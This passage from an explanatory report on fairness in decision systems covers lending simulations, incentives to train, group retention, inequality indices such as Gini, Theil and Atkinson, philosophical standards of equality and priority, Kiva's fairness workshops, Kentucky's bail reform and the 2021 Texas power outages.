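The difference was large in simulations with 500,000 applicants drawn from US credit score data, 88% of them white and 12% Black. A default cost the lender five times what it earned on a repayment, and a refusal lowered the applicant's score by 50 points. Both versions lowered the threshold for Black applicants. The Rawlsian version kept the white threshold near 600, but the egalitarian version raised it to 700 when fairness had a weight of about 0.4. Because most applicants were white, the losses among them outweighed the gains, and the lender did best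 by giving egalitarian fairness no weight.

Under the Rawlsian version, low fairness weights were poor choices in every setting. The table shows the range of weights that were poor choices for each number of points added by repayment. Default always removed 150 points.

| Points added by repayment | Fairness weights that were poor choices | Threshold for Black applicants at the lowest weight that was not |
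|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

The threshold for Black applicants was about 655 with no weight on fairness. The more a repaid loan improves someone's prospects, the more a lender loses later by being strict.

### Gains that come from borrowers' decline

The lender in these simulations measured its results in money, and refusing someone cost it nothing. A lender that judges itself by accuracy also counts refusing a person who would have repaid as an error, which makes a perverse gain possible.

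Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, repaying leaves that chance unchanged, and defaulting reduces it to 20%. If the lender refuses, the applicant returns with the same 50% chance, and the lender will be wrong about half of such people. If it lends, half of them default. The lender then refuses the defaulters when they next apply, and is wrong about only 20% of them. It is still wrong about half of those who repaid, so its expected error rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%. Lending makes the lender's later decisions more accurate because defaulting makes some borrowers predictably unlikely to repay.

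Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in a deliberately extreme simulation, where repaying a loan added nothing to an applicant's credit score and defaulting removed 150 points. As the weight on fairness rose, Black applicants became less likely to repay, and the accuracy-based loss improved while the money-based loss never did. This is steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense, and it happened under a policy that approved more Black applicants.

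Fairness measures can mislead in the same way. Suppose a measure counts only refused applicants who would have repaid. If being refused harms some of them so much that they can no longer repay, they drop out of the count and the measure improves. A lender that reports better accuracy and fewer wrongful refusals may therefore have harmed its applicants, and only their later circumstances would show the harm. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against concluding that fairness is justified only when it reduces the lender's losses.

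### Incentives to gain skills

Borrowers in these models do not choose how likely they are to repay, but workers can choose whether to train, and that choice depends on what they expect employers to do. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows that preferential selection can encourage or discourage training.

In this model, employers see a worker's result on an imperfect test but cannot see whether the worker has the skills for a better job. Workers train if training costs less than the value of the job multiplied by how much training raises their chance of getting it. Suppose the job is worth $20,000 and workers' training costs are spread evenly between zero and $20,000. Half of trained workers pass the test and half get an unclear result. A quarter of untrained workers get an unclear result and the rest fail.

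| Whom employers promote | Chance if trained | Chance if untrained | Value of training | Share who train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who pass | 50% | 0% | $10,000 | 50% |
| Also those with unclear results | 100% | 25% | $15,000 | 75% |
| Also two-thirds of those who fail | 100% | 75% | $5,000 | 25% |

Training improves a person's chance of getting a job most when the hiring standard is moderate. If the standard is very strict, training may not be enough to get the job, and if it is very lax, people can get the job without training.

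A stereotype can be self-fulfilling even when two groups start out identical. Suppose employers lose four times as much by promoting an untrained worker as they gain by promoting a trained one, so they promote only workers who are at least 80% likely to be trained. They believe that 75% of group B and 50% of group A have trained. They therefore judge a worker with an unclear test result to be 86% likely to be trained if the worker is from group B, but only 67% likely if from group A, and they promote only the group B worker. These standards lead 75% of group B and 50% of group A to train, which makes the employers' beliefs accurate.

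Now a regulator requires equal promotion rates. Group B's rate is about 81%, and employers can match it in group A in two ways. If they promote everyone with a pass or an unclear result, 75% of group A will train. The stereotype disappears, and the regulator can later drop the rule without undoing the gain. But employers who still think poorly of group A may expect too few passes and unclear results to reach 81%, so they also promote two-thirds of those who fail. Only 25% of group A then trains, half as many as before the rule, and the employers' low opinion is still correct. Coate and Loury call this patronising the group. With these numbers, this outcome can last only if group A makes up less than a fifteenth of the workforce. If group A were larger, employers would prefer to promote fewer people from both groups.

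Coate and Loury also describe when equal promotion rates are certain to remove the stereotype. Roughly, this happens when the test reveals little about who has trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even at the standard that rewards it most. Even then, employers' beliefs about the two groups can become equal because employers come to think less of group B. Where employers are likely to patronise, Coate and Loury consider it more reliable to reward workers directly for advancing than to make employers promote them.

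### When rejected people stop applying

People can also respond to rejection by giving up on the system altogether. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, describe a group's size as

next size = current size × share who stay + newcomers.

Suppose 100 newcomers join each of two groups every round. If 90% of group B and 80% of group A stay each round, group B settles at 1,000 people and group A at 500. A model retrained on this population will serve group B better, because group B supplies most of the data. If retention then rises to 95% in group B and falls to 70% in group A, group B settles at 2,000 people and group A at 333. Zhang and colleagues prove that when a growing group always gets better treatment and a shrinking one worse, a group's share of the population keeps falling once it starts to fall.

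Common fairness rules may not stop people from leaving. For example, a voice assistant could interpret the same share of each group's commands as requests to play music and still lose the users it misunderstands. The rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave across groups, such as a voice assistant's error rate or a lender's refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that organisations usually don't fully know what makes people leave.

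Withdrawal also distorts later audits. Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 applicants from group A, and the 60 it refused never apply again. The next year it approves 36 of the 40 who return. Its approval rate for group A rises from 40% to 90%, although it approves four fewer people.

### How much depends on the assumed dynamics?

The main objection to this work is that researchers assume how people respond to decisions and rarely estimate it. The US credit data supplied real score distributions and repayment rates, but the researchers chose how much a score rises after repayment (75 points) and falls after default (150 points). Coate and Loury's results come from a theoretical model, and Zhang and colleagues assume a rule for who leaves.

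The assumed effect of a refusal on an applicant's score can change which lending rule is better for a group. Liu and colleagues assume that refusals do not lower scores on average, noting that a declined application may lower a real score slightly, but by much less than a default. Valdrighi and colleagues' main simulations subtract 50 points from the score of everyone refused. If group A's applicants also lose 50 points when refused, the profit-seeking lender, which refuses 80 of them, lowers the group's average by 29.5 points, while the parity rule that approves 80% lowers it by only 13.9. The parity rule, which caused active harm when refusals were assumed harmless, is now better for group A because anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying has a higher expected score after a loan than after a refusal.

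Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the accuracy of their outcome model. But they argue that nobody can predict a fairness rule's effects without such a model, so a regulator who imposes parity also relies on assumptions, without stating them. They add that their approach requires knowing how a loan affects a borrower, which is easier to establish than what some rival methods require, namely how race affects everything else in the data. They study a single round of decisions because over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than what the lender decides.

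Valdrighi and colleagues describe their dynamics as "stylized". They tested three sizes of reward for repayment and found that some low fairness weights were poor choices in all three, which is modest evidence that this result does not depend on one particular reward size. They leave learning the dynamics from historical data to future work.

Liu and colleagues refute the belief that parity always protects the group it favours, since one plausible counterexample is enough. Their counterexample gives a particular lender much less guidance. Methods that search for the best long-run rule have the same weakness. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) reports that all the methods then available required strong assumptions about how the population would respond. A lender could begin to replace these assumptions with evidence by tracking the scores of both the people it approved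 and similar people it refused.

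## How are benefits and burdens compared across groups?

Judging whether outcomes are fairly distributed takes more than a record of them, such as a lender's data on its applicants over several years or a grid operator's log of power cuts. Someone also has to choose which outcome to count, whose outcomes matter, whether to count per person or per unit of need, how long a period to cover, and which standard of fairness to apply.

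Suppose four communities called Hill, Park, Mill and Dock have 1,000 homes each. In a 12-hour winter shortage, the grid operator's dispatch system cuts power to every home in Hill for 2 hours, in Park and Mill for 4 hours, and in Dock for 10. The homes therefore have power for 10, 8, 8 and 2 hours respectively. Park loses twice as many hours of power as Hill, the burden, but receives only a fifth fewer, the benefit.

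### Which outcome to count

The choice matters a great deal for homeless services in Los Angeles County, which in 2022 had more than 69,000 homeless people and about 30,000 permanent housing units. In 2018 a committee of the local homelessness agency reported that Black people seemed to be getting housing at the same rate as white people, but returned to homelessness more often than any other racial group. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to separate what caseworkers recommend, what people receive and what happens to them afterwards. People don't always receive what caseworkers recommend, partly because some landlords turn Black applicants away.

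Giving groups equal shares of housing usually leaves them with unequal outcomes. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would stay off the streets without help, and that a housing place raises anyone's chance of doing so by 30 percentage points. The groups are the same size, and the city has places for 40% of their members. If it houses 40% of each group, 72% of group A and 52% of group B stay off the streets. To bring both figures to 62%, the city would have to house about 73% of group B and 7% of group A.

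Jo and colleagues give the exact condition for achieving both kinds of equality at once:

(benefit of housing in B − benefit in A) × share housed = A's success rate without help − B's success rate without help.

If 40% are housed and the groups start 20 points apart, housing would have to help members of group B by 50 points more than members of group A. The city controls neither the starting difference nor how well housing works, so it will normally have to choose.

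### Per head or per unit of need

Helping every group at the same rate can also help the wrong people within each group. Los Angeles scores homeless people's vulnerability from 0 to 17. A city could house 40% of each racial group but choose the least vulnerable people, those with the lowest scores. Jo and colleagues therefore consider a rule that compares people with the same score, so that a Black and a white applicant who both score 12 have the same chance of being housed.

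The same issue arises with the four communities. Suppose the city opens a heated hall with 100 places in Park and another in Mill. Both communities then have one place for every ten homes. But if 200 homes in Park and 600 in Mill rely on electric heating, there is one place for every two of those homes in Park and one for every six in Mill.

Allocating by need does not guarantee equal outcomes, even when the score predicts risk perfectly. A vulnerability score measures how someone would fare without help, which may be a poor guide to how much help would improve their chances. Jo and colleagues prove that a rule that also considers expected benefit can do at least as well at narrowing the gap in outcomes. However, such a rule may pass over some of the most vulnerable people because they would benefit less. Comparing only people with equal scores can also miss disparities between groups. If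 more Black people have high scores, treating equal scores equally may leave Black people as a whole worse off.

### Whose outcome

A loan affects both the lender and the borrower, who may value the same decision differently. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives each party its own score, or utility. The decision-maker's utility might be its profit, while the decision subject's utility is what the applicant gains or loses. A regulator, which the paper calls a social planner, compares applicants' utilities across groups. As in Valdrighi and colleagues' simulations, an egalitarian regulator tries to close the gap between the groups and a Rawlsian one looks only at the worse-off group, but here both use each group's average utility.

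In the lending tests, a borrower who repays gains 10 points and one who defaults loses 5. A refused applicant loses 1 point if they would have repaid and nothing otherwise. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 50 of 100 in group B.

| Lender's policy | Average in group A | Average in group B | Gap | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 7.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
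| Lend to nobody | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

Lending to everyone gives both groups the same approval rate but very different gains. The Rawlsian regulator would prefer this policy, while the egalitarian regulator would prefer that the lender refuse everyone, even though that makes both groups worse off.

Gupta and colleagues plot the lender's utility against the regulator's score for many possible policies and keep those where neither can improve without the other getting worse. The parties compare these policies before choosing one. On a German data set of 1,000 credit applications, with separate rules for women and men, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian score. Closing the gap completely under the egalitarian score left it with less than 75%, a loss that a regulator who demanded a zero gap in advance might not have known about.

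Gupta and colleagues also find that choosing between decision rules at random can give a lender more options. Suppose one lending rule leaves group A ahead by 2 points and another leaves group B ahead by 2. If the lender picks one of the two rules at random for each applicant, the expected gap is zero. Two applicants with the same score may then get different decisions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a lender would have to justify this.

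Lotteries helped the egalitarian regulator only when the lender gained more from a repaid loan than it lost on a default. In Gupta and colleagues' synthetic lending data, the gain was about 64 times the loss. Liu and colleagues' lender lost four times as much on a default as it gained from a repayment, so a lottery would probably do little there. The applicants' utilities are also assumptions. Gupta and colleagues call for measuring what decisions are worth to the people affected, but they used fixed values in their own tests on five data sets, which they chose themselves or took from earlier work.

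### One year or several

Now suppose a second winter shortage in which Hill and Dock swap losses, so that Hill loses 10 hours and Dock loses 2, while Park and Mill again lose 4 each. Over both winters, Hill and Dock lose 12 hours each. An annual report would show a fivefold disparity between them each year, while a two-year report would show none.

Totals are the right measure when the hours are interchangeable and the same people bear them. A household that loses an hour of television one winter and gains one the next is probably no worse off. But 10 hours without heating may put a frail person in hospital, and a milder cut the following year won't undo that. For such harms, the operator should count how many homes had a dangerously long cut in each shortage. Totals are also misleading if half of Dock's tenants moved away between the winters, because those who left had the long cut but not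 the short one.

Timing also matters when an early burden affects later chances. If two groups each receive 100 loan refusals over two years, but group A receives all of its refusals in the first year, group A's members start building a credit record later. Comparing only the totals would miss this effect.

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) considers whether to compare people's present needs or their whole lives. He imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays or sports grounds for the poor. The treatment brings only slight relief, and everyone involved would prefer the holiday or the sports ground. If what matters is how well people's lives go overall, the poor should come first. Someone who still thinks relieving the pain is more urgent puts a present need ahead of helping people whose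 lives are worse overall. Parfit doesn't find this view absurd, but he points out that it is no longer egalitarian. A welfare office faces a milder version of this choice when it decides whether to rank applicants by their hardship this month or over the last ten years.

### Measuring the inequality

The simplest comparisons are the difference and the ratio between the largest and smallest burdens. For the first winter, the difference is 8 hours and the ratio is 5 to 1. Neither depends on the communities in the middle, so both would stay the same even if Park and Mill lost 10 hours each.

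The Lorenz curve plots the running share of the total burden across all communities, ordered from the smallest burden to the largest. Hill bears 10% of the 20 hours, Hill and Park together bear 30%, the first three bear 50%, and all four bear 100%. If the burdens were equal, the points would be 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, which form a straight diagonal line.

The Gini coefficient is twice the area between that diagonal and the Lorenz curve. An equivalent formula compares every community with every other:

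Gini = sum of the differences between all ordered pairs / (2 × number of communities² × mean).

The differences add up to 24 hours, or 48 when each pair is counted in both directions, so the Gini coefficient is 48 / (2 × 16 × 5) = 0.30, where zero means complete equality. Over the two winters together, the totals are 12, 8, 8 and 12, and the coefficient drops to 0.10. The coefficient also depends on which outcome is counted. The same power cuts in the first winter give 0.21 if we count hours of power instead of hours of cuts.

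Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, describe a related measure, the Hoover index. It is the share of the total that would have to be redistributed to give everyone an equal amount. Here it is 25%, because Dock would have to give 5 of the 20 hours to the others.

The Theil index compares each community's burden *x* with the mean *m*:

Theil = average of (*x*/*m*) × ln(*x*/*m*).

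The four terms are about −0.37, −0.18, −0.18 and 1.39, and their average, the Theil index, is 0.166. The index has no everyday meaning, but it gives large burdens heavy weight. Cuts of 2, 2, 8 and 8 hours would have the same Gini coefficient, 0.30, but a Theil index of 0.193.

The Atkinson index starts from a value judgment. It applies to benefits, so take the hours of power: 10, 8, 8 and 2, with a mean of 7. The index asks what equal number of hours for everyone would be just as good as this unequal distribution. The answer depends on a parameter ε, which expresses how much one dislikes inequality:

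equivalent hours = (average of hours^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε)).

When ε is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean. The index is the fraction by which the result falls below the actual mean.

| ε | Equivalent equal supply | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.55 hours | 0.065 |
| 1 | 5.98 hours | 0.146 |
| 2 | 4.71 hours | 0.328 |

Putting the cuts themselves into this formula would be a mistake, because the smallest numbers influence it most, and the smallest cuts fall on the best-off community. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, raises burdens to a power greater than 1, averages them, and then takes the matching root. With a power of 3, the cuts are as bad as a cut of 6.57 hours for everyone, because Dock's 10 hours dominate the average.

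None of these measures records who is poor. The concentration index does, by ranking communities by income instead of by burden:

concentration index = 2 × covariance of burden and income rank / mean burden,

where income rank runs from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest. (For four communities, the ranks are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.) If Dock is the poorest and Hill the richest, the index is −0.30, and the minus sign means that the burden falls mainly on the poor. If the burdens from poorest to richest were 4, 4, 10 and 2, the index would be exactly zero, although one community would still bear half of the total.

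| Measure | Value in the first winter | A change or difference it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 8 hours | Longer cuts in Park and Mill, up to 10 hours |
| Ratio | 5 to 1 | Whether the cuts last hours or minutes |
| Lorenz curve | 10%, 30%, 50%, 100% | A doubling of every cut |
| Hoover index | 25% | An hour moved from Park to Hill |
| Gini coefficient | 0.30 | One very long cut or two fairly long ones |
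| Theil index | 0.166 | A doubling of every cut |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0.146, for hours of power | A doubling of everyone's hours of power |
| Concentration index | −0.30, if Dock is poorest | Inequality unrelated to income |

### Splitting inequality between and within regions

The Theil index has one great practical advantage, which is that it splits exactly into inequality between regions and inequality within them. Suppose Hill and Park form the western region, and Mill and Dock the eastern one. The west bears 30% of the burden, with a mean of 3 hours, and the east bears 70%, with a mean of 7. The overall mean is 5, so the part between regions is

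0.3 × ln(3/5) + 0.7 × ln(7/5) = 0.082.

The part within regions comes from calculating a Theil index for each region and weighting it by that region's share of the burden. The indices are 0.057 in the west and 0.095 in the east, so this part is

0.3 × 0.057 + 0.7 × 0.095 = 0.083.

About half of the inequality therefore lies between the regions and half within them. If the operator gave both regions the same average burden, considerable inequality would remain between neighbouring communities. The Gini coefficient divides exactly into these two parts only when the regions' ranges of burdens don't overlap. Otherwise, it leaves a remainder that belongs to neither part.

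The split depends as much on how the regions are drawn as on the cuts. If Hill and Dock formed one region and Park and Mill the other, only about 12% of the inequality would lie between regions. The split also leaves out differences between homes in the same community. If half of Dock's homes had lost 8 hours and half 12, the average would still be 10, and none of these figures would change.

### Which distribution is fairer?

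An index can measure how unequal a distribution is, but a more equal one isn't necessarily better. If the operator rotated the power cuts so that every home lost 6 hours, the frequent switching would waste some electricity, so the four communities would lose 24 hours in total instead of 20.

| Standard | Current cuts (2, 4, 4, 10) | Rotation (6, 6, 6, 6) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | 20 hours | 24 hours | Current |
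| Equality | Gini 0.30 | Gini 0 | Rotation |
| Rawlsian, judged by the worst-off | 10 hours | 6 hours | Rotation |
| Mild priority to the worse-off (ε = 0.5) | As good as 6.55 hours of power each | 6 hours of power each | Current |
| Strong priority to the worse-off (ε = 2) | As good as 4.71 hours of power each | 6 hours of power each | Rotation |
| Sufficiency, if 7 hours of power is enough | 3 communities have enough | None has enough | Current |
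| Sufficiency, if 4 hours of power is enough | 3 communities have enough | All have enough | Rotation |
| Desert | Depends on what residents did | Depends on what residents did | Either |

**Equality.** Parfit distinguishes two reasons for wanting equality. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when someone has acted unjustly. If a storm had cut Dock off for 10 hours, a telic egalitarian would still regret the difference, while a deontic egalitarian might see nothing unfair in it. The distinction matters when a regulator decides whether an operator should make up for the effects of bad weather or only for those of its own choices.

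Telic egalitarians face what Parfit calls the levelling-down objection. If the operator cut everyone off for 10 hours, it would remove the inequality, but only by harming everybody outside Dock and helping nobody in it. The telic view implies that this is an improvement in at least one way, which many people find absurd. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can say that the cut would be worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this does not answer the objection, which is to counting the lost hours as an improvement in any respect. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. Deontic egalitarians avoid it, since they can want to make people in Dock better off without wanting to make others worse off.

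John Rawls argued that people should choose the rules of society without knowing what place they will have in it. Cousins turns this into a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then chooses which person in it the designer will become. The opponent always picks the worst-off person, so the designer makes that person's life as good as possible. Rawls was thinking of society's basic institutions rather than a single power company, but researchers now apply this rule to all kinds of decisions.

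Cousins reports that Robert Nozick considered this rule too averse to risk. A designer who was equally likely to become anyone would have reason to care about the average too. The rule also ignores everyone except the worst-off. It rates cuts of 2, 4, 4 and 10 hours no better than cuts of 10 hours for all, although the second plan takes 20 more hours from the other communities and does not help Dock. Petropoulos and colleagues describe a refinement that breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. They also describe compromises that minimise the total burden until the inequality becomes unacceptable and only then favour the worst-off, though someone still has to decide how much inequality is unacceptable.

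**Priority.** Parfit's alternative to equality is the Priority View, which holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." An extra hour of power in Dock counts for more than an extra hour in Hill because Dock has so little, not because Hill has more. The view therefore gives no reason to level down. Its weakness is that it leaves open how much more Dock's hour should count. Parfit accepts that this requires judgment, and in the table, mild and strong priority favour different plans.

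Harry Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency holds that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether people have equal amounts. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, explains that "enough" means a reasonable contentment that can differ from person to person, and argues that Frankfurt's original arguments for the doctrine have critical problems. A public body would have trouble both setting a threshold and counting who reaches it. If 7 hours of power is enough and the operator maximises the number of communities that reach it, the operator has no reason to improve Dock's supply from 2 hours to 6. It might even take Dock's last 2 hours to raise another community from 6 to 8. Measuring how far each community falls short would avoid this, but the body would again have to decide how much weight to give the worst shortfalls.

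**Desert.** If Dock's residents had ignored a request to save electricity while everyone else complied, they might deserve longer cuts. Parfit points out that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person. Cutting off four blameless communities for 10 hours each would treat them equally but give none of them what it deserved. A problem with this standard is that it can penalize people for bad luck. Dock may have used more electricity because its flats are badly insulated, and its residents no more deserve that than talented people deserve their natural abilities.

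### What Kiva's staff wanted to measure

Kiva, a US nonprofit, lets people lend as little as $25 to borrowers through its website. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries. Its recommendation system influences which borrowers lenders see, and therefore whose loans get funded. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. The employees designed fair search results for a new lender and fair recommendation emails for an existing one, then discussed how Kiva would know whether it had succeeded.

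Each group agreed on three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion, meaning how many lenders return to lend again, and the funding rates of loans that are about to expire or are nearly funded. Kiva staff argued that conversion measures fairness to borrowers because returning lenders bring more money, which funds more loans. But conversion and total funding could both rise while borrowers in one country kept waiting, so Kiva would also need funding rates by region and type of borrower, which Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest.

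The groups could not produce an overall assessment because the indicators affect one another, and nobody could predict what improving one would do to the rest. One employee proposed giving each indicator a starting weight and adjusting the weights by experiment. Another wondered whether checking if loans posted on the same day got funded equally fast would measure fairness at all. Staff also thought Kiva should know whether borrowers, lenders and its local partner organisations felt fairly treated, but struggled to say how to collect that information. For example, some lenders had lost money without understanding the risk, and one employee wasn't sure whether this was a fairness problem, though the lenders probably thought so.

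Staff worried that a clear photograph of a smiling borrower attracts money unfairly and that personalised recommendations trap lenders in an echo chamber, concerns that were separate from the distribution of loans. They also disagreed about how far Kiva should promote particular loans, which one employee compared to "playing God". Another suggested copying farmers' markets that move vendors between stalls during the year. This would give borrowers similar visibility over the whole period, though not on any given day, provided that each loan stayed on the site long enough to get its turn.

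Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues plan to build a dashboard that shows several indicators side by side to support discussion among staff. No borrowers or lenders took part in the workshops, so employees spoke for both. The researchers could not access lenders' details for privacy reasons, and language and distance made it hard to include borrowers.

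## How do differences between regions affect the result?

A statewide figure for a group is an average over the places where its members live. If courts in one region change their decisions more than courts in another, the statewide figures can show a racial gap that does not exist in any single court.

### Kentucky's bail law

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. By 2016 more than half of the gain had disappeared, according to Criminal Legal News. The extra releases also led to more defendants missing court dates or committing crimes while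 awaiting trial.

White defendants benefited more statewide because judges' leniency increased most in rural, mostly white counties. After accounting for these regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

In an invented example, a rural county has 800 white and 200 Black defendants, and an urban county has 200 white and 800 Black defendants. Both counties release 40% of each group. After a reform, the rural county releases 60% and the urban county 45%.

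| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Urban county | 90 of 200 (45%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
| Statewide | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |

Neither county has a racial gap, but the state has one of 9 percentage points. When each county treats the races alike,

statewide gap = (share of white defendants in the rural county − share of Black defendants there) × (rural release rate − urban release rate).

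In this example, the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.09. It would be zero if the two races were spread across the counties in the same way, or if the two courts released people at the same rate.

A 2019 study described by Criminal Legal News, probably Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, may complicate Stevenson's account. It found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release when a moderate-risk defendant was Black. This fits Stevenson's result if the overrides came mainly from strict urban judges who overrode recommendations regardless of race. But if the same judge treated Black and white defendants with the same score differently, the law also added a racial gap within courts. The two studies may also have measured different outcomes, because a bail order does not always lead to release. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate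 Justice* reports that defendants paid in 99% of money-bail cases in Hopkins County but only 17% in Wolfe County.

### Who is treated unfairly?

In the invented state, urban defendants of either race have the most obvious complaint. Under the same law, a white defendant in the urban county has a 45% chance of release, while a Black defendant in the rural county has a 60% chance. If urban cases are more serious, that might justify some of the difference. Otherwise, the difference is due only to which county's court hears the case.

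Black defendants also have a complaint as a group, since a statewide law raised their release rate by 8 points and white defendants' rate by 17. Equal treatment within each county doesn't rule out racial bias, either. If urban judges stayed strict because most of the people they see are Black, they might be just as strict with the white defendants in their courts, and the figures would look the same. A researcher could look for this by comparing urban counties with similar crime and caseloads but different racial make-ups.

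A defender of the reform could reply that everyone's chance of release rose by at least 5 points. Repealing it would close the gap only by levelling down, keeping 250 more people in jail. Raising the urban rate to 60% would also close the gap, by releasing 120 more Black defendants and 30 more white ones. The statewide rates would also match if the urban court released about 56% of its Black defendants and kept releasing 45% of its white ones, but two people with the same score in the same court would then have different chances of release. The county figures are therefore a reason to change how urban judges set bail rather than adjust anyone's score by race.

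### Who lost power in Texas?

Electricity dispatch raises the same issue, because a grid operator decides how much demand to cut and local utilities decide where. In February 2021 a storm brought Texas its coldest weather in more than 70 years. Power plants and gas equipment failed as demand for heating rose, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had utilities cut customers off to prevent a total blackout. *The 2021 Texas Power Crisis* (Flores, McBrien and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 4 million homes and businesses, or 31% of customers, had no power at the peak. The state attributed 210 deaths to the outages, but the true number may exceed 700.

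Researchers could not get outage records for individual homes, so they measured outages in other ways. Shah (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images of lights at night, with pixels about 450 metres across. Shah counted a pixel as having lost power if it was at least 1.6 standard deviations darker than usual, a threshold chosen to match utilities' county totals. In Houston, independent voltage sensors confirmed 89% of the outages this method detected, but the method missed 27% of the areas where the sensors recorded an outage.

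Flores and colleagues bought hourly utility counts for each county. Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, treated a drop in mobile phone activity as a sign of a power cut in Harris County, which includes Houston. Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, used a telephone survey, five months after the storm, in which 753 households in eight metropolitan areas reported how long their power had been off.

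| Study | Unit compared | Race or ethnicity | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Census block groups, mostly under 2,000 people | 33% of people cut off in areas with the largest minority share, 18–19% in mostly white ones | 22–24% cut off at every income level |
| Flores and colleagues | Counties | More Hispanic counties were likelier to have 10,000 customers off for a day | No clear difference |
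| Lee and colleagues | Census tracts in Harris County | Median Black share 20% in the hardest-hit tracts, 12% in all tracts | Median income $40,853 in the hardest-hit tracts, $56,429 in all tracts |
| Grineski and colleagues | Households | 58.6 hours for Black households, 34.8 for white ones | No clear difference |

All four studies found some racial or ethnic disparity, but they disagree about its size and about income. Lee and colleagues found that the worst-hit parts of Harris County were poorer. Shah saw no clear racial pattern within that county, and found that richer areas were slightly more likely to lose power after adjusting for other factors. The studies may disagree partly because phone activity falls when people leave home or cannot charge their phones. A family with a car charger might keep its phones on through a long power cut, so phone activity partly reflects how well people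 coped.

The satellite estimate itself changed a great deal. *Disaster Response and Equity*, from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, recounts that an early Rockefeller Foundation report put the gap at 47% in areas with many minority residents and 10–11% in mostly white ones. That report used monthly composite images as its baseline for normal lighting. When Shah, who had worked on the report, later used nightly images, the ratio between the two kinds of area fell from more than four to less than two.

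Surveys and utility records also differ on the total time without power. *New Report Details Impact of Winter Storm Uri on Texans* (Stipes) reports that 69% of respondents to a University of Houston online survey lost power, for an average of 42 hours. That is about 29 hours per respondent, while Flores and colleagues' utility data imply about 18 hours per customer. People may have overestimated the length of their outages, or utilities may have under-reported them. The comparison between groups still holds if the error is similar for every group, but nobody has established that it is.

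### Sparing the hospital's neighbours

Texas law requires utilities to give priority to areas with hospitals, police and fire stations and water plants. Utilities generally switch off whole circuits, so homes that share a circuit with a hospital keep their power too. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that in Austin such facilities are less common in poor neighbourhoods and in those where most residents are Black or Hispanic. According to E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, 62% to 77% of customers had no power on the morning of 16 February in two East Austin postcodes that are historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents, compared with 8% in the adjacent downtown postcode.

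Exempting some circuits lengthens the cuts on all the others. Suppose a city has 100 circuits with equal demand and must cut demand by 30%. If the utility rotates the cuts evenly,

hours off per day on each remaining circuit = 24 × share of demand to cut / share of circuits not exempt.

With no exemptions, every circuit is off for 7.2 hours a day. With 40 exempt circuits, the other 60 are off for 12 hours. With 70, the other 30 are off all day, so the outages no longer rotate.

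Now suppose the 40 exempt circuits include 30 of the 50 in a rich district and 10 of the 50 in a poor one. Every non-exempt circuit still loses power for 12 hours, but the average is 4.8 hours in the rich district and 9.6 in the poor one. The utility could give both districts an average of 7.2 hours by cutting power to each non-exempt circuit for 18 hours in the rich district and 9 in the poor one. It would then treat homes on non-exempt circuits differently according to their district, much as the invented court would treat defendants differently according to their race.

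Statewide, exemptions seem to explain little of the racial gap. Shah found that a critical facility in a block group lowered the odds of an outage by only 16%, and Flores and colleagues found no clear link between outages and the number of hospitals in a county. Neither study had data on which homes shared a circuit with a hospital, so both may understate the effect of exemptions. Even so, that effect would have to be much larger to explain the gap between 33% and 18%.

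### Rotating the cuts

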